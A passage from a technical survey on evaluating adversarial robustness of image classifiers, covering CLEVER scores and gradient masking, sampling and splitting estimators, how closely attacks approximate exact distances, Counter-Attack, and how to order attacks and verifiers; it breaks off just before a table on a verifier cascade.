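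In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used Reluplex, an early complete verifier, to compute exact distances for two tiny MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. The average CLEVER score was 0.043 against an exact average of 0.078 on one network, and 0.039 against 0.068 on the other. The same paper introduces Fast-Lin, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation. On a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average distance of 0.031 in 0.16 seconds per image on one processor core. CLEVER's estimate was 0.071, and attacks succeeded at 0.129. On networks this small, a certificate takes less computation than the CLEVER estimate, though it is looser.

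None of these comparisons measures how well CLEVER ranks inputs, and the previous section showed that even a valid lower bound can rank them badly. In the toy network with R = 1, the largest gradient norm is 2 around both (0, 0) and (−1, 0). If CLEVER finds this maximum, both points score 0.5, although their exact input margins are 0.5 and 1.

A later version adds curvature. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, use the gradient norm b at the input itself and the largest curvature a within the ball. With a gap of γ, no change smaller than

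(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

can close the gap. For the curved examples above, the formula gives 0.5 for u, which is exact, and 0.84 for v, which is safely below 1.5. It applies only to networks with smooth activations, and a again has to come from samples.

On a small CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as the target, the original score and its curved version had almost the same average, 0.024 and 0.026. But the curved version was higher for 82% of images, by 58% on average, and the original was higher for the rest, by 77% on average. These disagreements hardly matter when comparing two networks by their average scores, but they matter a great deal when the scores decide which images get formal verification or a stronger attack.

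### Gradient masking and the dispute over CLEVER

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks and scores, making the model look more robust than it is. The gradients may be zero or very noisy, or may point in an unhelpful direction, even though adversarial examples still exist. Some defences cause masking by adding a step with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. Masking can also arise by accident, for example when a network trained only against weak one-step attacks learns a loss surface on which one-step attacks fail.

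Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple counterexample. Take any vulnerable network and round each pixel before the network receives it, using the staircase function

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c.

With c = 255, this only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network is about as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and random samples almost never land exactly on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

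CLEVER's theory assumes that the function has no jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp to satisfy this assumption. If the ramps cover a millionth of the range of a single variable, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 random samples all miss them. Numerical rounding can have a similar effect, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, and Goodfellow points out that its score only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee one.

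In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues reply that the score is meant for designers who know how their own network processes its input. Such a designer can see the staircase and work around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transformation in the forward pass but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. They add that CLEVER uses logits rather than probabilities, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that sampling many random points helps it escape small flat areas. In the notes to their code, they call Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper" and reject the argument about digital computers because software can compute gradients by automatic differentiation.

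Their experiment supports the reply for known transformations. They tested a 121-layer network on 100 ImageNet images, with and without masking steps in front of it. With BPDA, masking no longer inflated the score. For random target classes, the average score was 0.36 without a transformation, 0.26 with each colour channel reduced to 3 bits, and 0.28 with JPEG compression.

This doesn't settle the dispute, because BPDA only helps an evaluator who knows which step hides the gradients. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates to users who know about the problem and can remove it. The remaining objection concerns masking that nobody has noticed. Automatic differentiation doesn't help there, since it correctly returns a gradient of zero for a saturated unit. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way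 to measure it without designing an attack for each network.

The simpler ratio of margin to gradient has the same problem. In both scores, a gradient that is too small makes the estimated distance too large, so gradient masking moves vulnerable inputs to the robust end of the ranking, where an evaluator looking for failures is least likely to check.

### Random noise and rare failures

Random sampling needs no gradients. The evaluator draws n points from the ε-ball, runs the network on each, and uses the share that changes class as the score. Any sampled point that changes class is an adversarial example. If none does, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million forward passes for one input.

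An input can have a tiny failure rate under random noise and still have an adversarial example very close by. If a CIFAR image's logit gap falls by one unit for each unit added to any of its 3,072 pixel values, an attacker who raises every value by ε lowers the gap by 3,072ε. Independent uniform noise between −ε and ε in each value mostly cancels out, and changes the gap with a standard deviation of only ε√(3,072/3) = 32ε. If the gap is 320ε, the attacker can close it by raising every value by about a tenth of ε. Random noise would have to lower the gap by ten standard deviations, which happens less than once in 10²² draws.

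Failure rates can also rank inputs misleadingly. If the gap in this example is reduced to 50ε, noise changes the class about 6% of the time, and the input margin is 1.6% of the budget. A second input could have a gap of the same size that depends on only one pixel value, with a slope of 55. Noise would change its class about 5% of the time, but its input margin would be 91% of the budget. The failure rates are almost the same, although the second input's boundary is more than fifty times as far away.

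Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, make rare failures easier to measure. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones. It measures how close a point is to failing by

s(x) = max_{j≠i} ( f_j(x) − f_i(x) ),

which reaches zero when another class catches up. The method starts with N random points and keeps the tenth with the highest s. It copies these until there are N points again, then moves each copy through M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the lowest s among the points it kept. Then it repeats the selection with the new points. Each round multiplies the estimated failure probability by about 0.1, so an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 20 rounds. The method stops when s reaches zero or when the estimate falls below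 a chosen minimum, which it reports as zero.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, while plain random sampling found none for 8 of them, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

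Splitting is much slower on larger networks. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, each estimate for a single image and budget took 5 to 15 minutes. With the settings from the collision experiment, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each round needs about ten million forward passes. An evaluator with that much time per input could run a strong attack or a verifier instead.

Webb and colleagues designed the method for failures that occur by chance. They acknowledge that someone facing an adversary may care more about the distance to the closest counterexample, and that their method can miss counterexamples that occupy too small a share of the ball. In one experiment they set the minimum probability to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even an estimate below that threshold doesn't prove an input is robust.

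### Consistency under everyday changes

A cheaper approach replaces thousands of random points with a few ordinary image edits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* studies a score based on six of them: a rotation of 2 degrees, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. For each image, let S be the share of edits that leave the class unchanged and D the average change in the network's confidence. The consistency score is

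C = ½S + ½(1 − D).

The score takes seven forward passes, one for the original image and one for each of six edits. The study measured it taking 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

Most of the study tests whether the consistency score can identify wrong classifications, not vulnerable inputs. On clean images, consistency did worse than plain confidence in every family of networks. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.819 for consistency, 0.876 for confidence and 0.874 for the logit margin. For vision transformers, it was 0.855 for consistency and 0.891 for confidence. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged classes identified errors no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508.

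A short inequality explains much of this. Let Δ be the list of changes that an edit causes in the logits. The class can change only if the fall in the winning logit and the rise in a rival's logit together cover the logit margin, so a change of class implies

d_out(x) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂.

For example, a margin of 2 just closes if the top class's output falls by 1 and the runner-up's rises by 1, and ‖Δ‖₂ is then √2. Consistency can therefore add information beyond the margin only if the size of Δ does. Among images with similar margins, the size of Δ separated correct from wrong classifications with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

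The score did help on images that were already corrupted. On images with added noise, its AUROC for finding errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. It also separated clean images from PGD-attacked ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 at a budget of 2/255. Confidence scored 0.37 on the same task, worse than guessing, because the attack makes the model very confident in the wrong class. An attacker who knows about the score can evade it by also keeping the new class stable under the edits. This lowered the detection AUROC at 4/255 to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks still changed the class, against 98% without that condition. None of these results show which clean images are vulnerable, and triage has to identify those before any attack takes place.

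### A certificate against six edits

The same inequality gives a statistical certificate that needs only the logit margin of a new image. The evaluator first applies the six edits to n calibration images, which need no labels, and records for each image

R(x) = √2 · max_k ‖Δ_k‖₂,

where k runs over the edits. For a chosen error rate β, the threshold is the m-th smallest of these values, with m = (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 calibration images and β = 5%, it is the 951st smallest. A new image passes if its logit margin is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability that it passes and that one of the edits still changes its class is at most β.

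This guarantee held in all 84 runs. At β = 5%, an average of 23.2% of images passed, and only 0.02% of all images passed and then changed class. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of photographs.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because β limits the share of all images that both pass and change class, not the error rate among the images that pass. If only 1.2% of images pass, a limit of 5% would hold even if every one of them changed class. The error rates measured in the experiments are encouragingly low, but the guarantee allows much higher ones.

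The certificate covers only the six edits at the strengths used in calibration, so it doesn't cover a rotation of 3 degrees, two edits combined, or an arbitrary change within an ε-ball. An image that passes can still have an adversarial example nearby, so it isn't certified in the sense used for verifiers. The guarantee can also fail when new images differ from the calibration images, for example because they come from another camera.

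### Detectors trained on weak attacks

A detector can also learn to recognise images that are easy to attack. The pseudo-margin from the previous section does this for one network at a time. Raina and Gales try to predict which images will be vulnerable on a network that wasn't used to train the detector.

They start with three CIFAR networks of different designs and 10,000 images held back from training. To label the images, they use FGSM, an attack that computes a single gradient and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

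δ = ε · sign(∇ loss).

An image counts as attackable for a given network if the smallest perturbation size ε found to change its predicted class is below 0.05, and as robust if that value is above 0.39. For each network, one detector is trained to identify attackable images and another to identify robust ones. Both detectors have one hidden layer and take that network's features as input.

For a new image, the method averages the probabilities from the three detectors. To predict whether an image is attackable on every network, it also raises the average to a power of at least 1, because fewer images meet that stricter condition. The power doesn't change the ranking, so triage needs only the average. Scoring an image takes one forward pass on each of the three original networks and none on the target.

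The test uses new images and a fourth network, a wide ResNet. The detector's results for images that are hard to attack were mixed, as described earlier. Even on CIFAR-100, where it clearly beat the target network's own confidence, its F1 score was only 0.39. F1 is never lower than the smaller of precision and recall, so either at most 39% of the images it flagged were hard to attack, or it found at most 39% of the hard-to-attack images.

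The design also includes a test against PGD, a stronger attack than the one used to produce the labels. Raina and Gales report that FGSM and other attacks rank images in almost the same order, which suggests that a stronger attack mainly requires different thresholds. However, the networks were ordinary ones without adversarial training. On a network with masked gradients, a one-step attack can fail on a vulnerable image. If the training labels came from such a network, the detector would learn to classify those images as robust.

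The detector can also miss images that are vulnerable on the target network but on none of the three original ones, because their features on those three networks may not show the vulnerability. Raina and Gales evaluate such images separately and expect the detector to do best on images that are attackable on every network. It is therefore better suited to choosing images that are generally worth checking than to ranking images for a particular network.

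### Costs and failures compared

Some robustness measures give a single number for a whole network, so they cannot be used for triage. One example from the consistency study is the gap between a network's accuracy and its average consistency score. On a set of retinal scans, the networks without fine-tuning were only 57% to 66% accurate but had an average consistency of at least 0.93, so many of their wrong classifications were stable. The gap is a useful warning about a network, but it cannot rank one scan ahead of another. The same is true of an average CLEVER score, although the individual scores behind it can rank inputs.

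| Score | Cost per input | Requirements | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by gradient norm | 1 forward pass and 1 backward pass per competing class | Useful gradients | Curvature, inactive units and gradient masking distort the distance |
| CLEVER | About 51,000 to 512,000 gradients per target class | Useful gradients throughout the ball | Can exceed the true distance, with no warning |
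| Plain random sampling | About 3 million forward passes to show a failure rate below one in a million | Only the network's outputs | Misses rare adversarial examples, even very close ones |
| Multilevel splitting | About 10 million forward passes per round at the standard settings | Only the network's outputs | Measures how common failures are, not how near |
| Consistency under six edits | 7 forward passes | A fixed set of edits | Adds almost nothing to the margin on clean images |
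| Certificate for six edits | 1 forward pass after calibration | Calibration images from the same source | Covers no other changes, and few images may pass |
| Detector trained on weak attacks | 1 forward pass on each of 3 other networks | Thousands of attacked training images | Misses weaknesses specific to the target and inherits errors in the attack labels |

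## How close does a quick attack come to the true distance?

Ngnawé and colleagues judged the logit margin against distances found by the FAB attack, and those distances may be larger than the true ones. An evaluator who runs an attack because a verifier is too slow faces the same uncertainty. On networks small enough for the true distance to be computed exactly, the best of several attacks overestimates it by only a few per cent on average. Researchers have tested larger networks much less, and the few results are less encouraging.

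### Seven attacks against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi measured the error directly, under the ℓ∞ norm, on 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways, which gave nine networks. They then ran seven attacks on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example found. Besides the already mentioned PGD, FGSM, DeepFool, CW attack and uniform noise, they used BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified point and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

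The exact distances came from MIPVerify, a solver that uses the mixed-integer encoding described earlier to find the nearest adversarial example and prove that no nearer one exists. It could take up to two hours for one image here, even though Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found it to be 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

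Marro and Lombardi ran the attacks with slow "strong" settings and again with faster "balanced" ones:

| Dataset and settings | Average overestimate | Images within 1/255 of the exact distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong | 4.09% | 79.8% | 0.992 |
| MNIST, balanced | 4.65% | 77.8% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 2.21% | 98.4% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 2.04% | 98.7% | 0.998 |

R² is the share of the variation in exact distances that a straight-line fit to the attack distances explains. A constant overestimate doesn't lower it, so R² would be 1 even if every attack distance were exactly 10% too large. The third column is a weaker test than it looks, because a 2% overestimate amounts to 1/255 only when the distance is 50/255.

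The full process, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on a single machine with a six-core processor and a modest graphics card. Across about 40,600 pairs of image and network, the full process averaged 1.1 core-hours per pair and the balanced attacks averaged 0.7 seconds. The comparison is rough because the figure for the full process also covers the strong attacks and the hardware was different. Marro and Lombardi also spent about three months choosing the strong settings by hand, and someone with a new kind of network might have to repeat some of that work.

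The overestimate varies widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the overestimate for the strong settings, followed in brackets by the share of images left out because the solver had not proved its answer optimal. The networks in the last column also use a penalty and pruning that make them easier to verify.

| Architecture | Parameters | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with pruning |
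|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.5% (5%) | 2.5% (0.4%) | 2.1% (18%) |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.4% (25%) | 4.3% (14%) | 4.8% (24%) |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.5% (14%) | 8.8% (3%) | 4.8% (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.6% (19%) | 4.4% (18%) | 0.3% (7%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.4% (44%) | 3.2% (41%) | 1.4% (18%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.1% (0%) | 3.1% (0%) | 2.4% (0%) |

On all six architectures, the attack overestimated the true distance by more after adversarial training than after standard training. This matters for triage because adversarially trained networks are the ones on which the logit margin ranks inputs well. On the worst of these networks, the attack distance was within 1/255 of the exact distance for fewer than half of the images.

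Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples from the solver and the attacks as a dataset, UG100. The developer of a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its distances with the exact ones without rerunning the solver.

### How many attacks are enough?

An evaluator may not want to run seven attacks on every input. Marro and Lombardi tried every combination of the attacks. For each number of attacks, they picked the combination with the highest R² among those that succeeded on every image.

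| Attacks in the pool | MNIST, strong settings | CIFAR-10, balanced settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD: 11.0% | DeepFool: 6.1% |
| 2 | PGD, CW: 8.0% | DeepFool, Brendel–Bethge: 2.5% |
| 3 | PGD, CW, Brendel–Bethge: 4.7% | DeepFool, Brendel–Bethge, BIM: 2.2% |
| 7 | All: 4.1% | All: 2.0% |

Two attacks were nearly as good as seven on CIFAR-10, and three were on MNIST. These figures slightly overstate how well the small pools do, because the pools were chosen and scored on the same images. FGSM and uniform noise added essentially nothing. Noise alone overestimated the distance about fivefold on MNIST and more than tenfold on CIFAR-10, as expected from the earlier example in which random changes mostly cancel out.

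An attack's average error when run alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to a pool of attacks. The Brendel–Bethge attack alone overestimated MNIST distances by 18.5%, far more than PGD did. Yet removing it from the full pool raised the overestimate from 4.1% to 6.8%, a larger increase than removing any other attack caused. It evidently does well on some images where the gradient-following attacks do badly.

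More computation didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the Brendel–Bethge attack overestimated distances by 51% with the balanced settings and by 509% with the strong ones. The strong settings allowed 25 times as many steps but made each step a hundred times smaller, so the attack probably ran out of steps while still far from the nearest boundary. The other attacks in the pool compensated for this failure, but an evaluator running a single attack would have had no other results to correct the overestimate.

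DeepFool is the natural choice when time is very short, because its first step already aims for the estimated boundary. Marro and Lombardi also tested five of the attacks with limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the network. They left out CW and Brendel–Bethge, whose number of calls depends on how many images are processed together. They conclude that DeepFool isn't the strongest attack but gives adequate distances within very few calls. This conclusion fits CIFAR-10 better than MNIST, where DeepFool with its own settings overestimated distances by 22% and came within 1/255 on only 44% of images.

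### Errors gather at the budget

A small overestimate changes few verdicts. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and an attack always reports a distance 4% too large. It misses a vulnerable input only if the true distance is between 7.69/255 and 8/255, where the extra 4% puts the reported distance over the budget. If 1,000 inputs have true distances spread evenly from 0 to 16/255, about 19 fall in that range. The attack gives the right verdict on the other 981, and it never labels a robust input vulnerable.

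In this example, dividing every reported distance by 1.04 removes all 19 errors, but real overestimates vary from input to input. If the attack is exact on half of the inputs and 8% too high on the other half, the average overestimate is still 4%, and the uncorrected distances again give about 19 misses. Dividing by 1.04 now leaves about 9 misses and creates 10 false alarms among inputs just above the budget. The total number of errors hardly changes, and an input can now be labeled "vulnerable" even though the attack found no adversarial example inside the budget.

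A low average error can also include a few large errors. An attack that is exact on 95% of inputs and 80% too high on the rest has the same 4% average error. It would miss only about 11 of the 1,000 inputs, but some of those would have true distances as low as 4.5/255, well below the budget. The high R² values suggest that such large errors were rare on Marro and Lombardi's networks.

Their own correction is a straight line,

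corrected distance = α₁ · (attack distance) + α₀,

which they fit to images with known exact distances. Ordinary regression would make the line right on average. Quantile regression instead places it so that a chosen share of the exact distances falls below it. With the share set to 1%, the line gives a cautious estimate, and only about one image in a hundred should be closer to the boundary than its corrected distance suggests.

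They tested this by fitting the line to four fifths of the images and checking it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. In 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the exact distances fell below the 1% line. In the remaining combination, the average was 4.1%. The 99% line was less reliable, covering only 90% of images on one MNIST network, but an evaluator has little use for it because the uncorrected attack distance is already a guaranteed upper limit on the exact distance.

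The correction requires exact distances for a sample of images on the same network, which an evaluator of a large network lacks. Reusing a correction from another network is risky, because the average overestimate ranged from 0.2% to 9.5% even among these 18 small networks. Triage often doesn't need a correction, since multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

### Does the accuracy carry over to larger networks?

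None of the 18 networks had more than two hidden layers, and the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 56%. The excluded images are also a concern, because an image that is hard for the solver may also be hard for attacks. A larger box leaves more ReLU units undecided, so images far from the boundary were probably excluded most often. CIFAR-10 C is the only architecture with no exclusions, and its overestimates of 2.1% to 3.1% are similar to those of the other CIFAR-10 networks. This is mildly reassuring, though CIFAR-10 C is also the smallest architecture.

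Marro and Lombardi knew of only one similar comparison, and it was much smaller. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the CW attack with Reluplex on ten MNIST images, with nine target classes for each. Reluplex ran out of time on some of these.

A test on somewhat larger networks gave a worse result. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, used three MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 units (roughly 270,000 to 530,000 parameters). For each network, they ran AutoAttack on 40 correctly classified images to find a starting distance for each image. A verifier-based search then looked for an adversarial example 2% closer, and kept tightening the limit until it proved that none existed for the chosen target class or 30 minutes had passed.

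The search found a closer adversarial example in 53.3% of the 120 cases. The median reduction was 22%, so AutoAttack's distance was at least 28% too large. The largest reduction was 58%, so in that case the attack's distance was more than double the true one. The actual errors may be larger, because a search that ran out of time may not have found the nearest example.

Network size may not be the whole explanation. Across all 120 cases, the average reduction was about 14%, which corresponds to an overestimate of at least 16%. On Marro and Lombardi's small MNIST networks, PGD alone was 11% too high, and it took their pool of attacks to bring the error down to 4%. AutoAttack works at one fixed budget and doesn't return a smallest distance, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*, so the result may depend partly on how Wu and colleagues searched over budgets.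 Running the seven-attack pool on the same three networks would separate these explanations. So far, an error of 2% to 5% has been shown only for very small networks and a carefully tuned pool.

Even strong attacks can miss adversarial examples in a network trained to hide them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks on artificial data to misclassify ten chosen points each and to resist attacks everywhere else. Of the 260 planted adversarial examples, 206 escaped both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. The misclassified regions are tiny. On one network with a perturbation budget of 0.5, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 from correctly classified inputs.

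These networks are a possible case rather than a typical one, since Zhou and colleagues needed a special loss and 5,000 rounds of training to produce them. But a defence could also hide adversarial examples by accident, such as through gradient masking, which is a known problem. A low error on undefended or conventionally trained networks is therefore weak evidence about an unusual defence.

Because of software bugs, three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, certified some of the benchmark inputs that had planted adversarial examples. A similar bug in MIPVerify could make an "exact" distance too large. Marro and Lombardi's data are a partial check on this, since no attack found an adversarial example closer than the one MIPVerify found.

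For networks with millions of parameters, there seem to be no exact distances to compare with. Ladner and colleagues report that even verification benchmarks usually lack a known answer for their hard instances. Lower bounds from incomplete verifiers can't replace exact distances, because they may be far too low. Tjeng and colleagues found a significant gap between such bounds and the exact distance even on small MNIST networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares lower bounds on the logit gap with the upper bounds that PGD finds under the ℓ2 norm. On its largest CIFAR-10 network, the bound from α-CROWN, a common linear relaxation, fell rapidly as the perturbation grew. The paper's own, tighter method brought the lower bound closer to PGD's upper bound, but a difference remained.

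Researchers therefore compare attacks with one another. *AttackBench* (2024) rates 102 attack implementations by how close they come to the smallest distance that any attack found. Scionis and colleagues use a similar rating on 30 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and AutoAttack reaches at least 98% on all of them under ℓ∞. These ratings are useful for comparing attacks, but they don't account for adversarial examples that every attack misses. AutoAttack could have rated just as well on the networks where Wu and colleagues found its distance estimates 28% too high, if the other attacks had missed the same closer examples.

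### Counter-Attack and its one-sided guarantees

Marro and Lombardi studied attack distances because they wanted to use attacks as a defence. Their scheme, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each input as it arrives. If the attack finds a point within ε of the input that the model classifies differently, the system flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower but more reliable classifier, such as a person.

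A system that flags every input for which an exact attack finds a different class within ε will stop every adversarial example within that budget. Suppose an adversary changes an image x into x′, less than ε away, and the network now picks another class. The exact attack on x′ must find a different class within ε, because x is that close and has one, so the system flags x′. The system also flags every genuine input within ε of the boundary, which would be every input on a network with no robust inputs.

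An adversary with a larger budget must find a misclassified point with no other class within ε of it. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which theorists believe is strictly harder than NP, while running the exact defence is only NP-hard. Like their other results, this one describes the worst case, and they expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice when the adversary's budget is much larger than ε.

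Replacing the exact attack with a faster method preserves only part of the guarantee. With an ordinary attack, every flagged input is vulnerable, but some vulnerable inputs can pass. If the system instead passes only inputs whose lower bound from a verifier is above ε, every input that passes is robust, but the system also flags some robust inputs.

The version with lower bounds still protects against adversaries. A sound verifier cannot prove x′ robust when x lies within ε and has a different class, so x′ can never pass. An ordinary attack does not guarantee this, because an adversary can search for an x′ from which the attack fails to reach the original class.

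Marro and Lombardi note that a system can combine attack distances with lower bounds. With a budget of 8/255, an attack distance of 7/255 shows that an input is vulnerable, and a lower bound of 8.5/255 shows that it is robust. An input with an attack distance of 9/255 and a lower bound of 5/255 remains unresolved. A corrected attack distance is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true distance. For example, dividing 8.2/255 by 1.04 gives 7.9/255, so the system flags the input even though the attack found no adversarial example within the budget.

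## Which inputs should go to a formal verifier, and in what order?

An evaluator needs a complete verifier only for the inputs that quicker checks leave unresolved. An attack and an incomplete verifier usually take far less time than splitting the problem into cases, so it makes sense to run both first and pass on whatever remains. A robustness score can help decide which of the two to try first on each input, and which of the remaining inputs to verify first when there isn't time for all of them.

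### Attack first or bound first?

Suppose an attack takes a seconds and succeeds on an input with probability p, while an incomplete verifier takes b seconds and certifies the input with probability q. At most one of them can succeed, because no input is both vulnerable and robust. If the evaluator stops at the first success, the average time is

attack first: a + (1 − p)·b

verifier first: b + (1 − q)·a

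Attacking first is faster when p/a is larger than q/b, so the check with the better chance of success per second should go first.

For example, suppose the attack takes 2 seconds and the incomplete verifier takes 1 second. On an input with a small logit margin, the attack might have a 60% chance of success and the verifier 5%. Running the attack first then takes 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 for running the verifier first. On an input with a large logit margin, the attack might have a 2% chance of success and the verifier 80%. Running the attack first then takes about 3 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for running the verifier first.

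These savings are small compared with the time a complete verifier takes. If the verifier needs 100 seconds per input, it adds an average of 35 seconds for the first input, which has a 35% chance of being settled by neither quick check, and 18 seconds for the second, where that chance is 18%. The order of the quick checks doesn't change either figure. Most of the saving comes from running both checks, which requires no score.

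A score can matter more when time is short, but the slowest inputs are probably in the middle of the ranking. In the toy network from the first section, the crude proof certifies the point (0, 0) for perturbation budgets below 0.25, and attacks can succeed once the budget passes 0.5. Only budgets in between require a tighter proof. Similarly, when inputs are sorted by logit margin, those with the smallest margins tend to have easy counterexamples, those with the largest tend to be easy to certify, and the slow cases tend to fall in the middle.

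Once the incomplete verifier has run, its bound may be a better guide to these slow cases than the logit margin, because the bound takes the perturbation budget into account. In the toy network with ε = 0.4, the logit of class B could reach 1.2 under the relaxation, against 1 for class A, so the input missed a certificate by 0.2. An input that misses narrowly probably needs fewer splits than one that misses by a lot, so someone who wants as many certificates as possible in a fixed time could start with the narrow misses.

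### When a wrong score costs more than time

If every input ends in a certificate or a counterexample, a bad score can waste time but cannot change the result. With a time limit, a bad order can also leave more inputs unresolved. The interval for robust accuracy is then wider but still correct.

Reported robust accuracy can be wrong when an evaluator uses a score in place of verification. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 correctly classified images, verifies the 600 with the smallest logit margins, and counts the other 400 as robust. If 12 of those 400 are vulnerable, the reported robust accuracy is 1.2 percentage points too high, and the evaluator can't detect the error from the results. The evaluator could avoid it by counting the 400 as unresolved, or by running a fast incomplete verifier on them, which may certify many.

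Some tools make a similar substitution. One is SobolBox, which finished last of seven tools in the 2025 verification competition, according to the report by Kaulen and colleagues. It samples points in the box, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and can report that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

The competition's scoring only partly discourages guessing. A correct answer scores 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and an unresolved problem scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses count as correct. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer. They reject a claim of robustness only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false claim that no tool refutes still scores 10 points.

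### What verifiers already do

Current verifiers already run quick checks before slow ones. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) studies three of them: α,β-CROWN, Oval and VeriNet. All three start with an attack and an incomplete bound. If these don't settle the problem, α,β-CROWN and Oval compute a tighter bound before splitting it into subproblems.

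*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by the tool's developers, describes α,β-CROWN's main loop. The tool first tries a linear relaxation of the whole problem and splits it into subproblems only if the resulting bound is inconclusive. It can then handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

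Users can change the order of these steps. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software can call α,β-CROWN, documents the bounding method that runs before branch-and-bound. One option, off by default, drops the rival classes that the fast CROWN pass rules out, so the slower α-CROWN pass skips them. In its settings for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, MathWorks runs the attack after the initial bounding instead of before it.

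NNV, another tool in the 2025 competition, uses a longer sequence of steps. It first checks a fixed number of sample points for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. Its developers choose the starting step for each benchmark, for example beginning with the exact analysis on suitable problems.

These descriptions all give an order for a whole set of problems, and none mentions choosing it for each input by logit margin. Anyone who adds a score to such a verifier should therefore measure the saving against the full default sequence, because a comparison with branch-and-bound alone would include savings that the quick checks already provide.

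### A cascade of verifiers

Maleki and Adibi's method, Cascading Robustness Verification (CRV), uses only incomplete verifiers, arranged from fastest to slowest. It runs them on an image one at a time until one produces a certificate or none is left. The order is the same for every image because Maleki and Adibi chose not to use rules that depend on the input.

Let S₁, …, S_t be the sets of images that the verifiers would certify on their own, out of n images in total. Their theorem states that

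certified share = |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_t| / n ≥ max_i |S_i| / n.

A certificate from a sound verifier is valid regardless of the other verifiers' results, so the cascade certifies every image that at least one of them can certify. It therefore certifies at least as many images as the best single verifier. This holds only if every verifier is sound, because any false certificates from a faulty verifier would count toward the total.

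If verifier i takes an average time T_i per image, the total time is

n·T₁ + (n − |S₁|)·T₂ + … + (n − |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_{t−1}|)·T_t.

The experiments use two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. LP-NN was trained with the linear relaxation that serves as the fast verifier, and Grad-NN was trained with a different method. The slow verifier uses a semidefinite relaxation (SDP) and takes about 35 minutes per rival class on a six-core processor, so certifying one image against all nine takes more than five hours.

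In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and times are averages per image. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, as explained below.

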